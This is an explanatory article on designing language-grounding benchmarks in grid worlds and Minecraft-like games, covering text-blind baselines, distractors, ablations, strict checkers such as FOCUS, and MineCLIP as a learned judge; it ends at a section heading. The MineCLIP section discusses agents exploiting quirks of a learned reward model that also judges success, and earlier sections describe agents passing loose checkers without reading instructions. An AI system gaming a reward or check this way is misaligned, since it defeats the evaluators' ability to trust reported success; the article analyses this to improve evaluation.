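# Design properties of grid-world and Minecraft-style benchmarks for language grounding

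## What language grounding means and how a game world tests it

Language grounding means linking words to the objects, events and actions of a world, so that an agent's behaviour depends correctly on both the words and the world. An agent here is any program that perceives a situation and chooses actions. Researchers test for grounding by placing an agent in a simulated game, giving it English text and watching what it does. Many of the games are grid worlds, flat boards on which the agent moves from square to square. Others borrow from Minecraft, a video game in which players dig up materials, craft tools from them and build with blocks. A benchmark is a collection of such tasks with a fixed scoring method, and most benchmarks report a success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent completes the task.

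A success rate is easy to misread. An agent that has learned to walk up to whatever is in the room will always succeed at "go to the red ball" if the ball is the only object there. Interpreting the success rate therefore requires a definition of grounding that an agent can fail to meet.

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how the symbols inside a computer program could mean something to the program itself, and not only to the people who read its output. His example was a person trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads to more characters and never to a thing in the world. He was building on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room (1980), a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese produces flawless Chinese replies by following rules about the shapes of the characters. As a solution, Harnad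 proposed that the simplest words would name categories the system had learned to pick out through its senses, and all other words would build on those. According to *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Searle's argument covers neural networks as well as symbolic AI, whereas Harnad aimed only at symbolic AI and thought the problem solvable. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) reports that other writers have since extended Harnad's problem beyond symbols.

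Benchmark designers adopted Harnad's phrase, and *ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of household chores, cites him in its opening lines. But no game can settle his question, because a game records only behaviour, and the man in the Chinese Room gives all the right answers without understanding Chinese. The benchmarks therefore use a narrower notion. *RTFM* (Zhong, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2019) defines language grounding as interpreting language in a non-linguistic context. The definition at the head of this section makes the idea testable by also requiring the agent to behave correctly.

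### The game as a decision process

All these games run in a loop. At each step, the agent receives an observation, which is what it can perceive at that moment, and chooses an action. The game then updates the world. Sometimes the agent also receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. An episode is one play from the start to success, failure or a time limit.

*CrafText Benchmark* (Volovikova, Gorbov and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical test. At the start of each episode, a program randomly draws an instruction, along with a function that checks whether the agent has carried it out, and then creates a world. The checker runs after every step, and the episode ends when it reports success, the agent dies or the steps run out. Success earns a reward of 1. The agent also receives the underlying game's rewards for discovering new achievements, divided by 50. An agent that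 ignored its instruction could still earn some of that bonus, so its training reward and its final success rate are different quantities.

The formal name for this set-up is a partially observable Markov decision process. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, and "partially observable" means that the agent does not see the whole state. Volovikova and colleagues write theirs as the tuple (S, A, O, T, R, G, γ):

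- S is the set of states, every configuration the world can be in, including the parts out of the agent's sight.
- A is the set of actions.
- O is the set of observations. In CrafText each observation contains a partial view of the world and also the instruction, I.
- T is the transition function. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ follows when the agent takes action a in state s. It is a probability because the same action can have different outcomes; the state can also change through things the agent did not do, such as a creature moving.
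- R is the reward function. It depends on the state, the action and the goal.
- G is the set of possible goals.
- γ is the discount factor, a number that shrinks later rewards. At 0.99, the value the CrafText team set for most of its trained agents, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of an immediate one.

(Textbook versions add a function that fixes which observation each state produces. The CrafText tuple leaves it implicit.)

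The agent must find a policy, a rule for choosing actions from observations, that maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards, Σ_t γ^t · R(s_t, a_t, g), given the first observation. Because it sees only part of the world, it must also keep a running estimate of the rest.

Language enters this formula through g. The reward depends on g, but the agent receives the goal only as a sentence, I, and has to work out g from it. An agent that guesses g wrongly earns no reward for the instruction, however well it moves and crafts.

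Hanjie, Zhong and Narasimhan (2021), in *Grounding Language to Entities and Dynamics for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, present a game called Messenger, in which the agent must always fetch a message and carry it to a goal without touching an enemy. They define the game as a tuple (S, A, O, P, R, E, Z, M), where P is the transition function, E the set of entities (the creatures and objects on the board), Z a set of written descriptions, and M the map from each description to the entity it describes. The agent is given Z but not M, P or R. Grounding in Messenger therefore means working out which symbol on the board a sentence describes, whereas in CrafText it means working out a goal from a sentence.

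Skill in one environment does not necessarily carry over to another. In *SILG*, Zhong, Hanjie and colleagues (2021) put five language-grounding environments, including Messenger, behind a common interface. They found that many recent improvements to agents brought no significant gain outside the environment they were designed for.

### Change the text, then change the world

Under the working definition, a benchmark can test grounding by changing the text while keeping the world fixed, then changing the world while keeping the text fixed. A grounded agent changes its behaviour correctly in both cases.

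Suppose a room has a red ball to the agent's left and a blue key to its right. Told "go to the red ball", the agent turns left. If the experimenter changes the text to "go to the blue key" and leaves the room alone, the agent should turn right. If the experimenter instead keeps the original text and swaps the two objects, the agent should also turn right, because the ball is now there. An agent that always heads for balls fails when the text changes, while one that has learned to treat "go to the red ball" as a code for "turn left" fails when the objects are swapped.

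Agents of that second sort exist. Shridhar and colleagues trained a version of their household agent on the instructions without the images. In test rooms familiar from training, it still met 3.9% of the conditions that make up the tasks, compared with 7.4% for the same model with images. It did so by following the step-by-step directions and memorising where common objects such as microwaves tend to appear in the picture. In unfamiliar test rooms, it met 6.6% and the model with images met 7.1%, so the images helped very little there.

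Some benchmarks have one half of the test built in, varying either the text or the world while the other stays the same. Two Messenger games can look identical on the board and differ only in their text and hidden rewards. CrafText generates a new world after it samples the instruction, so the same instruction appears in many worlds. For evaluation, Volovikova and colleagues ran each instruction in 50 different worlds.

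Robotics researchers have recently begun to measure the effect of the text separately. *STAGE* (2026) tests whether changing only the instruction, with the observation and the agent's state fixed, produces the corresponding change in the action. *InstructMove* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind on a robot-control model called π0.5, over 100 fixed scenes. With the original instruction, the model lifted the right object in 48% of scenes. When the instruction named a different visible object, the model lifted that one in 53%. This is evidence that the model uses the words to find its target, which a success rate on the original instructions alone could not have shown.

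The word "correctly" in the test matters because an agent can react to text without understanding it. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) altered the instructions given to robot models and compared the resulting actions with the original demonstration. This comparison can show that language influences the action, but not that it does so correctly, a limitation stated in the paper.

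The correct response to an altered instruction depends on how it was altered. *Does Continual Imitation Learning Remain Grounded?* (2026) sorts altered instructions into paraphrases, minimal contrasts (small edits that change the meaning) and instructions that do not fit the scene at all. A paraphrase should leave the robot's behaviour unchanged, a minimal contrast should redirect it, and an instruction with no valid target should at least not lead the robot to do the original task. Of the training methods compared, DMPEL showed the largest shift in its actions when the text changed, yet it still reached the original goal in 50.8% of trials with instructions that did not fit the scene.

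The agent should also respond only to relevant changes in the world. If it is told to go to the red ball, moving the ball should change where it goes, but repainting a box in the corner should not affect its behavior.

### Goals, rules and hints

Text in these games does one of three jobs, and the job affects what a good score can prove.

Text in a game world can set a goal through an instruction, such as "put the red ball next to the box on your left". Hanjie and colleagues point out that tests using only instructions tie the words closely to the actions, so what the agent learns tends to be specific to the tasks it trained on.

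Text can also describe the rules, as a manual does. A manual might tell the agent which creature is dangerous but not where to walk, so the agent has to combine the description with what it sees to choose an action. If the rules never changed, the agent could learn them by trial and error without the manual, so RTFM and Messenger change the rules from game to game. RTFM, by Zhong and colleagues, provides both an instruction that names a team of monsters to defeat and a document that the agent must use to work out how.

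The remaining job of language is to give hints, which are advice about how to reach a goal the agent already has. *MineDojo* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a large set of Minecraft tasks, lists the goal text and the "guidance" separately in each task's definition. For the goal "bring a pig into Nether" (the Nether is Minecraft's underworld), the language model GPT-3 wrote guidance that advised finding a pig, attaching a lead to it and then clicking on the portal with the pig in tow. The last step is wrong because players enter a portal by walking into it, and a goal can't be wrong in this way. An agent can also succeed without a hint, so the only way to find out whether it used one is to remove the hint and compare the results. Fan and colleagues did not give the guidance to their own agent.

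In practice, language can also give an agent new evidence that changes what it does later, such as a correction from a person or an answer to the agent's own question. *What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports* (2026), a survey, has a category for this use of language, and it excludes systems that detect their own failures but don't change their later behaviour as a result. The benchmarks below mostly leave out such exchanges, with CraftAssist the main exception.

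### The seven benchmarks

*BabyAI* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues, 2018) uses a grid world of rooms, doors, keys, balls and boxes. The world is two-dimensional because 3D worlds need far more computation. The agent sees only the 7-by-7 patch of squares in front of it, and it can walk, carry objects and unlock doors. It receives an instruction in a small artificial subset of English. These instructions often leave out steps. For example, "open a door" may require finding the key first.

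The board in RTFM (Read to Fight Monsters) shows each monster or item as a written name in its square. The agent picks up items and fights monsters by stepping onto them. It receives a goal, a document of rules and a line describing what it is carrying, and at the end of the game it gets a reward of +1 for winning or −1 for losing.

Messenger uses symbols instead of names on its 10-by-10 grid. The agent can move in four directions or stay put. It reads a manual made up of descriptions written by crowd workers, who might call the same thing an "airplane", a "jet" or a "flying machine". The agent is not told which symbol those words refer to.

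CrafText combines features of grid worlds and Minecraft. Volovikova and colleagues built it on Craftax, a fast two-dimensional game with Minecraft-like gathering and crafting. The agent sees part of the map, chooses among 43 actions and follows instructions such as "Place the table two steps to the left of the lake." The team used GPT-4 to word the instructions and wrote the functions that check whether the agent followed them.

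*CraftAssist* (Gray, Srinet and colleagues, 2019) describes a bot that joins Minecraft as another player and takes requests through the chat window. It also stores remarks such as "that brown thing is a shed". The bot perceives block types directly instead of colours, and it carries out orders through scripted routines for actions such as moving, building and digging. It has no built-in objective or reward, because the human players set the tasks and judge the results. Szlam, Gray and colleagues (2019), in *Why Build an Assistant in Minecraft?*, chose this design deliberately to make language understanding easier to study, and they considered scripted actions acceptable. Anyone who wants to measure CraftAssist's success rate has to define their own reward function.

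MineDojo also uses the full three-dimensional game. The agent acts as a player would and gets a goal in English, sometimes with guidance. For 1,581 tasks, such as crafting a particular tool, a function checks the game's state to determine whether the agent succeeded. Another 1,560 are creative tasks, such as "build a haunted house with zombie inside", which Fan and colleagues evaluate with a model trained on Minecraft videos.

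ALFRED is a 3D household simulator rather than a grid world or a Minecraft environment, but it is included here because comparisons of these benchmarks include it. Volovikova and colleagues list it with them, and SILG contains ALFWorld, a version of ALFRED that replaces the images with text. In ALFRED itself, the agent sees the room in first-person images and chooses among 13 actions. To handle an object, it must also mark that object's pixels in the image. People wrote the text, which consists of a goal ("Rinse off a mug and place it in the coffee maker") and step-by-step directions. Volovikova and colleagues describe the setting as a kitchen, but only 30 of its 120 scenes are kitchens; the rest are bathrooms, bedrooms and living rooms.

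## Making success depend on reading the instruction

Every benchmark of this kind has a text-blind score, the success rate of an agent that receives no text or ignores it. Only success above that score can count as evidence that an agent understood the text. Designers can lower this score, and researchers can measure it by removing the text and rerunning the agent.

BabyAI has 19 levels of increasing difficulty, and an agent can solve some of them without reading the instruction. In GoToObj, one of the simplest, the agent stands in a single room with one object, and the instruction names that object. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues, who introduced BabyAI, point out that this level needs no language. GoToRedBallGrey adds distractors, which are objects irrelevant to the task, but Farama Foundation's *BabyAI Environments* still lists it as a level without language. The distractors are all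 grey and the target is always the red ball, so an agent can learn to go to whatever isn't grey.

In GoToLocal, the target changes from episode to episode and the room contains distractors, so an agent that ignores the text has to guess. The rooms range from five squares across with two distractors to eight squares across with seven.

### What a guesser scores

Suppose a room holds k different objects, each equally likely to be the target. If touching a wrong object ends the episode, a text-blind agent wins 1/k of the time, or 12.5% with eight objects. If touching a wrong object has no consequence, the agent can try one object after another until it touches the right one. Its success rate is min(m, k)/k, where m is the number of objects it has time to visit. It wins half its episodes if it has time to visit four of the eight objects, and every episode if it has time to visit all eight.

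BabyAI follows the lenient rule. Farama Foundation's *Go To Local* documentation page says an episode ends only when the agent reaches the named object or time runs out, and its page for the one-object level lists the same two endings. These pages describe the maintained version of the benchmark, because the BabyAI levels are now part of a grid-world library called Minigrid, according to the notes to *BabyAI 1.1* from Mila, the Montreal institute where BabyAI began.

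Visiting a wrong object takes extra steps, which lower the reward in BabyAI. A successful episode earns 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / steps allowed), and a failed one earns nothing. Suppose the limit is 100 steps and the agent needs six steps to get from one object to the next. An agent that reads the instruction walks straight to the target and earns about 0.95. A text-blind agent in a room of eight objects also succeeds every time, but it visits 4.5 objects on average to find the target, which takes 27 steps and earns about 0.76.

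Training on this reward therefore favours reading, but the success rate alone isn't enough to tell whether the agent learned to read. This matters in BabyAI, where Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues count a level as solved once an agent succeeds in 99% of episodes. An agent that doesn't read the instruction would fall far short of that threshold with only one guess, but could pass it by searching the room quickly enough.

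A designer can also require the agent to commit to an answer. In another Minigrid task, Farama Foundation's *Go To Object*, the agent has to stand next to the target and choose an action called "done". This stops an agent from succeeding just by passing the target on its way to something else. It prevents success by trial and error only if a wrong "done" ends the episode in failure, since otherwise the agent could choose "done" beside each object in turn.

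### Distractors that resemble the target

Even if the first wrong touch ends the episode, an agent can often succeed by reading only part of the instruction. GoToLocal's instructions name one of six colours and one of three shapes. In a room with a target and seven distractors of random colour and shape, an agent that doesn't read the instruction would win about 17% of the time under this rule. That is slightly more than 1/8 because a distractor sometimes matches the description exactly. An agent that reads only the shape word would win about 47% of the time. One that reads only the colour word would win about 72%, because on average just over one of the seven distractors shares the target's colour.

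An agent could score 72% in such a room by learning six colour words and ignoring everything else, and that score would look like fairly good language understanding. Adding more random objects is an inefficient remedy. For "go to the red ball", a red key and a blue ball are better distractors than many grey boxes, because an agent that reads only "red" may go to the key and one that reads only "ball" may go to the blue ball. With just those two distractors, an agent that reads only one of the two words succeeds half the time.

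This weakness turned up in gSCAN, a grid-world benchmark that Ruis, Andreas and colleagues published in 2020 to test whether models can handle new combinations of familiar words. Its commands look like "walk to the small red circle". *ReaSCAN* (Wu, Kreiss and colleagues, 2021) showed that a model could do well on gSCAN without working out how the words of a command fit together, and that many details of the commands and scenes made no difference to success. Word order was one such detail, because each command describes a single object, and the words "circle", "red" and "small" pick it out in any order. Too few of the distractors also resembled the target closely enough to mislead a model that skipped a word. If a scene contains only one red circle, for example, a model can find it without using the word "small".

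ReaSCAN's commands describe the target through its relations to other objects, such as a circle in the same row as a blue square. Its distractors include objects that fit part of the description, so a model that ignores a clause can choose the wrong one. The two neural models that Wu and colleagues tested did substantially worse on ReaSCAN than on gSCAN. Some of that drop presumably comes from the commands being longer and harder, so it doesn't measure how much the models had relied on shortcuts.

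### Taking the text away

In a rich environment, nobody can calculate the text-blind score by hand, so researchers train a second copy of the agent without the text. This is a form of ablation, which means removing a component to see what it contributed. Shridhar and colleagues did this for ALFRED, a benchmark of household chores, and also tested copies that received only the goal or only the step-by-step directions.

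ALFRED has two scores. Task success requires every condition of the task to be met at the end, while goal-condition success gives partial credit. For example, "put a hot potato slice on the counter" has four conditions, and an agent that slices a potato and carries a slice to the counter without heating it meets two of them. The table gives Shridhar and colleagues' test-set results separately for rooms that did and did not appear in training.

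| What the agent received | Tasks completed, familiar rooms | Conditions met, familiar rooms | Tasks completed, new rooms | Conditions met, new rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images only | 0.2% | 5.0% | 0.2% | 6.6% |
| Images and goal | 0.1% | 5.0% | 0.2% | 6.9% |
| Images and directions | 2.7% | 8.2% | 0.5% | 7.2% |
| Images, goal and directions | 2.1% | 7.4% | 0.5% | 7.1% |
| People, on 100 sampled tasks | – | – | 91.0% | 94.5% |

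In familiar rooms, the agent with all the text completed about 32 of 1,533 tasks, while the agent without it completed about three. Shridhar and colleagues conclude that both vision and language are necessary for ALFRED, and their results support this for familiar rooms. The comparison in new rooms shows little because even the agent with text failed almost every task, completing about eight of 1,529, against about three for the agent without text.

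Partial credit makes the text-blind agent look better than it is. In new rooms it satisfied 6.6% of the goal conditions, compared with 7.1% for the agent given every input. According to Shridhar and colleagues, it did this by interacting with kinds of objects it had encountered in training. The goal-condition scores alone don't show that the text hardly matters in ALFRED, or that the agent had learned a useful amount about housework.

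A further experiment got round the low scores by testing one piece of a task at a time. The researchers moved the agent through an expert's demonstration up to a certain point and then left it to complete the next sub-goal alone. In familiar rooms, the agent without text scored 87% at heating things and the agent with text scored 85%. By that point the demonstration has already brought the agent to a microwave with food in hand, and there is only one sensible thing left to do. Walking to the right place was another matter, with 28% for the agent without text and 49% for the agent with it. Switching things on or off in new rooms showed the largest gap, 4% against 54%. Averaged over all the sub-goals, the text was worth 8 points in familiar rooms and 15 in new ones. (These scores also take account of how many steps the agent used.)

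The text therefore matters only at some steps of a task. An agent could easily pass a benchmark made mostly of steps like the heating step without reading the instructions, however long they were.

Several later ALFRED systems dropped the step-by-step directions and did better than systems that used them. One of these, *FILM* (Min, Chaplot and colleagues, 2021), uses a language model to identify which of ALFRED's seven task types the goal sentence describes and which objects it mentions, then fills in a ready-made sequence of sub-goals for that type. Separate components build a map of the room and search for the objects. FILM completed 24.46% of tasks in new rooms using the goal alone, and 26.49% when it was also given the directions.

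The agent of Shridhar and colleagues relied almost entirely on the directions and hardly at all on the goal, while FILM achieved most of its performance with the goal alone. An ablation thus describes an agent together with a benchmark, and how much of ALFRED's text is needed depends on the agent. FILM's success also depended on the small number of task types, which allowed its designers to write the sequences in advance. To get the right plan from a goal sentence, the system only had to classify the sentence as one of seven task types and identify the objects. This is a real use of language, but a much narrower one than following a page of human-written directions.

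### What the checker accepts

All of these results also depend on the success checker, which is the program, model or person that decides whether the agent has done the task. ALFRED's checker is a program that examines the state of the room when the episode ends. For the hot potato slice, it accepts any heated potato slice on any counter, regardless of what else the agent did. The agent may take up to 1,000 steps, while the expert demonstrations average 50, so it has ample time to wander.

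Shridhar and colleagues also report a path-weighted score, which penalises detours by multiplying success by L\*/max(L\*, L), where L\* is the number of actions in the expert's demonstration and L is the number the agent took. An agent that succeeds with twice as many actions as the expert gets half credit, and one that takes 1,000 actions where the expert took 50 gets 5%. As with BabyAI's shrinking reward, an agent can still stumble on success but earns little for it.

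This problem is more serious in Minecraft-like games because some goals are steps toward others. A player who wants a furnace has to gather wood, make a wooden pickaxe and mine stone. A checker that only tests whether the agent collected wood will pass an agent that was trying to make a furnace.

*CrafterDojo* (Park, Cho and Ahn, 2025) gives an idea of how often an agent can succeed without instructions. It uses Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft, from which CrafText's game Craftax descends. Crafter has 22 achievements, such as collecting wood, defeating a zombie and making a stone sword. Park and colleagues trained an agent called C-VPT, which takes no instructions, to imitate expert play. Over 100 episodes averaging about 6,300 steps, it scored 97.7 out of 100 on the game's standard measure, a type of average of its success rates on the 22 achievements. If a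 benchmark paired the instruction "make a stone sword" with an episode of that length and checked only whether a stone sword appeared, C-VPT would almost always pass without receiving the instruction.

### FOCUS, a strict checker for CrafText

*Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (Volovikova, Sorokin et al., 2026) introduces FOCUS, an instruction set meant to remove this loophole from CrafText. It has more than 900 instructions, which together use over 1,500 different words. Atomic instructions contain a single goal, such as "craft a furnace", while Combo instructions join several, such as "craft a furnace and then collect wood".

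In FOCUS, an episode succeeds only if the agent achieves everything the instruction requested and triggers no extraneous achievements. The rule can't sensibly apply to prerequisites, since an agent must make a pickaxe before it can make a furnace, but an agent asked only for a furnace fails if it also makes a sword. Volovikova and colleagues argue for the rule because shared subtasks let an agent learn a general routine that collects reward without connecting it to the instruction's words.

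If ten single-goal instructions are equally common, an agent that always runs one routine covering all ten goals succeeds every time under a loose checker. Under the FOCUS rule, it can satisfy at most one of the ten, because a fixed routine always produces the same set of achievements. With k equally common instructions, the rule therefore limits the agent's success rate to 1/k, as BabyAI does by ending the episode at the first wrong object.

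An episode counts as a success only if the agent satisfies the instruction and chooses an action called DONE to signal that it has finished.

Volovikova and colleagues used FOCUS to test their own training method, SuperIgor, in which a language model reads the instructions and a separate agent acts. The language model, Qwen2.5-14B, extracts a list of possible subtasks from the whole set of instructions. It then predicts which subtasks must come before others and uses these predictions to expand each instruction into several candidate plans. The acting agent receives one step of a plan at a time, never the instruction itself, and chooses DONE to move on to the next step. It earns the instruction's reward only after completing the whole plan.

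Because that reward is so rare, the agent starts with plans that contain a single skill. Once it succeeds at a skill in 70% of episodes, training adds plans that include at most one skill it hasn't mastered. The agent then attempts the candidate plans repeatedly, and the language model is retrained to prefer the plans that worked. This cycle ran twice.

On Atomic instructions, agents that learned from the instructions alone reached success rates of 0.10 to 0.19, compared with 0.34 to 0.44 for SuperIgor's agents. On Combo instructions, the rates were 0.08 and 0.21, respectively. An agent trained on human-written plans did better than both, reaching 0.56 to 0.65 on Atomic and 0.43 on Combo. A cost comparison in the same paper lists lower Atomic scores for two of the instruction-only agents, 0.03 and 0.06, so the advantage of plans may be larger than in the main results.

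Rewording the Combo instructions barely affected SuperIgor, which scored 0.20. Its score fell to between 0.12 and 0.17 on new combinations of familiar goals, while the score of the agent trained on human plans fell further, from 0.43 to about 0.22. Volovikova and colleagues take this as a sign that automatically generated plans generalise better. SuperIgor's drop is smaller, but the agent trained on human plans still scored higher on the new combinations.

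The paper's own ablations suggest that understanding the instruction explains only part of the gap between 0.10–0.19 and 0.34–0.44. The plan-trained agent reached 0.35 on Atomic instructions in the first cycle with the full method, but only 0.08 without the gradual introduction of skills and 0.06 without the prerequisite guesses. An agent that has a plan but no sensible order in which to learn its steps does no better than one that has only the instruction. Much of the gap therefore depends on whether agents can learn long sequences of actions from rare rewards.

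Volovikova and colleagues also tested language models as players, and the results support the same conclusion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.24 on Atomic instructions and 0.05 on Combo, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.14 and 0.04, though models like these understand what "craft a furnace and then collect wood" means. Newer models would probably do better, and the researchers found that scores were sensitive to the prompt and to how they described the game state. The strict checker makes a high score more convincing, but a low score on FOCUS can come from poor play as easily as from poor reading.

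FOCUS scores can't be compared directly with CrafText's original results because the success rules and instructions differ. Under the original rule, an agent succeeds as soon as the requested condition holds, even if it got there by accident or collected many other achievements first. Under FOCUS, the same behaviour fails, either because of the extra achievements or because the agent didn't signal DONE. An agent could therefore score lower on FOCUS than on the original CrafText without being any worse at following instructions, and the size of the difference would depend on how often it had benefited from the looser rule. Volovikova and colleagues also evaluated a softer variant of their baselines, in which the episode ends automatically on completion, but this changes only the DONE requirement.

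### Ten steps and the ingredients supplied

Park and colleagues instead kept the checker unchanged and removed nearly all the time in which an agent could succeed by accident.

The instruction-following agent, C-Steve-1, starts from C-VPT and adds a goal as input. A model trained on pairs of game clips and captions converts the instruction into a numerical description of what a clip of the finished task would look like, and the agent receives that description at every step. The six test tasks are placing a crafting table, placing a furnace, and making a pickaxe or a sword from either wood or stone. The agent starts each task with the necessary items in its inventory, such as three pieces of wood and one stone for the stone sword, and has ten steps. Providing the items separates following the instruction from the long process of gathering materials, and the short limit means that an agent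 that does other things first will run out of time.

Over 100 episodes per task, C-Steve-1 succeeded 79% to 100% of the time, depending on the task, and 87.8% on average. Unconditioned C-VPT did poorly, and the gap was widest for the furnace and the stone tools, which it rarely made by chance within ten steps. The same C-VPT, which doesn't read instructions, unlocks nearly every achievement in a long episode of the same game, so its weak results here come from the ten-step limit.

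C-VPT is also a fairer baseline than a random agent, because the inventory is a clue to the task. An agent holding stone is more likely to have been asked to make something from stone. C-VPT sees the same inventory as C-Steve-1 and still does badly, so the inventory alone can't explain C-Steve-1's success.

C-Steve-1 even uses a text-blind version of itself when it chooses an action. At each step it calculates how likely each action would be with the goal and without it, and combines the two:

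score(a) = (1 + λ) · log π(a | o, z) − λ · log π(a | o)

Here π(a | o, z) is the probability of action a given the observations o and the goal z, π(a | o) is the probability without the goal, and λ is a parameter that Park and colleagues set to 0.4. Suppose the agent has a 50% chance of making a sword and a 50% chance of making a pickaxe when given its goal, but a 10% chance of making a sword and a 50% chance of making a pickaxe without it. The formula raises the sword's share to about 66%, because the goal made the sword more likely but not the pickaxe. This method, called classifier-free guidance, favours actions that the instruction made more probable over those that the agent would have taken anyway.

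By design, the ten-step test shows only that the agent can tell six short commands apart and carry them out when everything it needs is ready. Given only the final goal and an empty inventory, the same agent never made an iron pickaxe in 100 episodes.

### MineCLIP, a model as judge

Nobody can write a program that checks whether an agent has succeeded at MineDojo's creative tasks, such as building a haunted house, because no simple property of the game state defines one. People can judge, as they do for CraftAssist, but they are slow and expensive, so Fan and colleagues used a model called MineCLIP instead.

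MineCLIP was trained on 640,000 pairs of short clips from YouTube videos of Minecraft play and the narration spoken over them. It learned to give a high score when a clip and a text match. To judge an agent, it compares the text of the goal with the latest 16 frames of what the agent sees. An episode counts as a success if its score passes a threshold the researchers set.

MineDojo compared MineCLIP's judgments of success with human ones on four tasks: finding a portal to the Nether, finding an ocean, digging a hole and laying a carpet. People assembled 100 successful and 100 failed attempts at each task. The paper measured agreement with the F1 score, which combines the share of the judge's "success" verdicts that are correct with the share of real successes it catches. The version of MineCLIP used as the judge scored between 97.4 and 100, so on its worst task it misjudged about five of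 the 200 attempts. A judge that called every attempt a success would score 66.7.

The original CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches ordinary images with captions, scored 48.7 on the portal task and 54.1 on the carpet task, both worse than always answering yes. It scored 98.4 on the ocean task, which Fan and colleagues suggest is because Minecraft's oceans look like real ones. If so, the ocean task was a rather easy test of a judge.

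These figures are good, but they cover only four of the 1,560 tasks, and all four are among the simplest. None resembles building a house, where a judge would have to recognise a finished structure from a few seconds of first-person video.

The larger difficulty is that MineCLIP also supplies the only training reward on the creative tasks. If MineCLIP wrongly associates some view or movement with "dig a hole", training will tend to find it, and the judge, which shares the error, will count it as a success. The judge's high agreement with people doesn't rule this out, because it was measured on a balanced set of attempts that people had selected. An agent trained for millions of steps against a scoring model can behave unlike anything in such a set.

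Results from Fan and colleagues give weak evidence that the agents were not mainly exploiting quirks of the model that judged success. The study used two versions of MineCLIP, one that takes the order of video frames into account and one that averages them, and only the order-sensitive version served as judge. According to its scores, the agent trained on the averaging version's reward found the portal in 89.8% of episodes, while the agent trained on the judge's own reward found it in 37.4%, with very large differences between training runs. If the agents were mainly exploiting the judge's quirks, the one trained directly on it should have had the advantage. The evidence is weak because the two versions were trained on the same videos and probably share many of their mistakes.

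The tasks with a programmed checker are more informative because the reward and the verdict come from different sources. The agent trained with the order-sensitive reward hunted a cow successfully in 83.5% of episodes, against 48.3% for an agent trained with a hand-written reward. The averaging reward led to a success rate of 0.0%, even though that version had agreed with people almost perfectly on the four creative tasks. For shearing sheep, the success rate was 12.1% with the order-sensitive reward and 52.3% with the hand-written one. All the MineCLIP-trained agents also received a bonus for real success on the programmed tasks. A model can therefore judge selected videos accurately and still provide a poor training reward, and the creative tasks have no separate checker to detect this. Having people judge the trained agents' episodes without seeing MineCLIP's verdicts would directly test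 how many of the successes it reports are real.

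## Games whose rules change and are explained in text

BabyAI changes the goal from one episode to the next but keeps the rules fixed, so a key always unlocks a door. RTFM and Messenger change the rules as well, and the agent must read a new manual in each game.

Suppose a game has one monster and two weapons, only one of which works. If the sword always works, the agent learns this within a few games and wins every game after that. If the game picks the working weapon at random each time, an agent that remembers a thousand earlier games still wins only half of the new ones. The agent can then win more than half of its games only by reading the manual, as long as nothing on the board reveals the answer and a wrong choice ends the game.

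Earlier manual-reading agents played a single game with fixed rules. *Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework* (2014) describes an agent that played the strategy game Civilization II with help from the text of its manual. It won 53.7% of games within the first 100 steps, while the best agent without the text won 26.1%. But the rules of Civilization II are the same in every game, so an agent without the manual could in principle learn them with more play.

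### RTFM's seven steps

To win a game of RTFM, the agent must defeat a particular monster with a weapon that works on it. For each episode, a program assigns monsters to teams and decides which weapon modifiers, such as "blessed" or "arcane", beat which elements (fire, cold, lightning and poison). The program then writes these facts as sentences in random order.

The board contains two monsters and two items. One monster belongs to the team the agent has to defeat, and the other is a distractor from a different team. Each item works on a different monster.

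In the example that Zhong and colleagues use to explain the game, the goal is "Defeat the Order of the Forest". The board contains a fire goblin, a poison bat, a fanatical sword and an arcane hammer. The manual has seven sentences, three about teams and four about elements. The agent has to do the following:

1. Read the goal and identify the team, the Order of the Forest.
2. Find the team's monsters in the manual, which are the goblin, the jaguar and the lynx.
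3. Check which of these is on the board. It is the goblin, and its element is fire.
4. Find the modifiers that beat fire, which are "fanatical" and "shimmering".
5. Look for an item on the board with one of these modifiers, the fanatical sword.
6. Pick up the sword.
7. Fight the fire goblin.

Only two of the seven sentences matter in this game, and the agent has to read the goal and look at the board to identify them. It loses if it fights the bat or meets the goblin without the sword. It can carry only one item and picks up whatever it steps on, so it also loses if it walks over the hammer on the way to the goblin.

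An agent that ignores the text has to guess both the item and the monster, so it wins at most 1/2 × 1/2 = 25% of the time. An agent that reads half of the text can win up to 50% of the time, either by finding the right monster and guessing the item, or by picking up either item and attacking whichever monster that item beats, without reading the goal.

In the simplest variant of RTFM, the monsters stand still, each team has one monster and each element has one modifier, so the agent can skip steps 3 and 5. Zhong and colleagues trained several agents on one set of rules and tested them on another. A plain convolutional network, a standard type of image-processing model, won 25% of games with unseen rules, no better than guessing, even though it had received the text. FiLM, which uses the text to scale and shift the features the network computes from the board, won 49%, and the researchers'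 own model, txt2π, won 83%.

FiLM, which scored 49%, seems to have learned to use only part of the text. Zhong and colleagues watched several cut-down versions of txt2π that had also scored 49% and found that these agents often picked up a random item and then attacked the correct monster. They had learned to use the goal to identify which monster to attack, but not to use the monster's element to choose a weapon.

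txt2π differs from FiLM in that the board also affects how the model processes the text. It has five layers, and each layer searches the manual again using a summary of what the previous layer produced. This suits a task in which the agent needs to find "fire" on the board before it knows to look for "fanatical" in the manual. The researchers removed three parts of the design in turn: the search of the manual based on the goal, the repeated search based on the board, and the influence of the board on the text. Each time the success rate fell to 49%.

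The 83% is an average over five training runs, with a standard deviation of 21 points. Zhong, Mu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Policy Learning via Language Dynamics Distillation*, attribute such spreads in RTFM to agents that learn some of the cross-references but not all. Their success rates rise in steps, so results vary widely when runs stop at different levels.

### Groups, sentence templates and the value of an easy start

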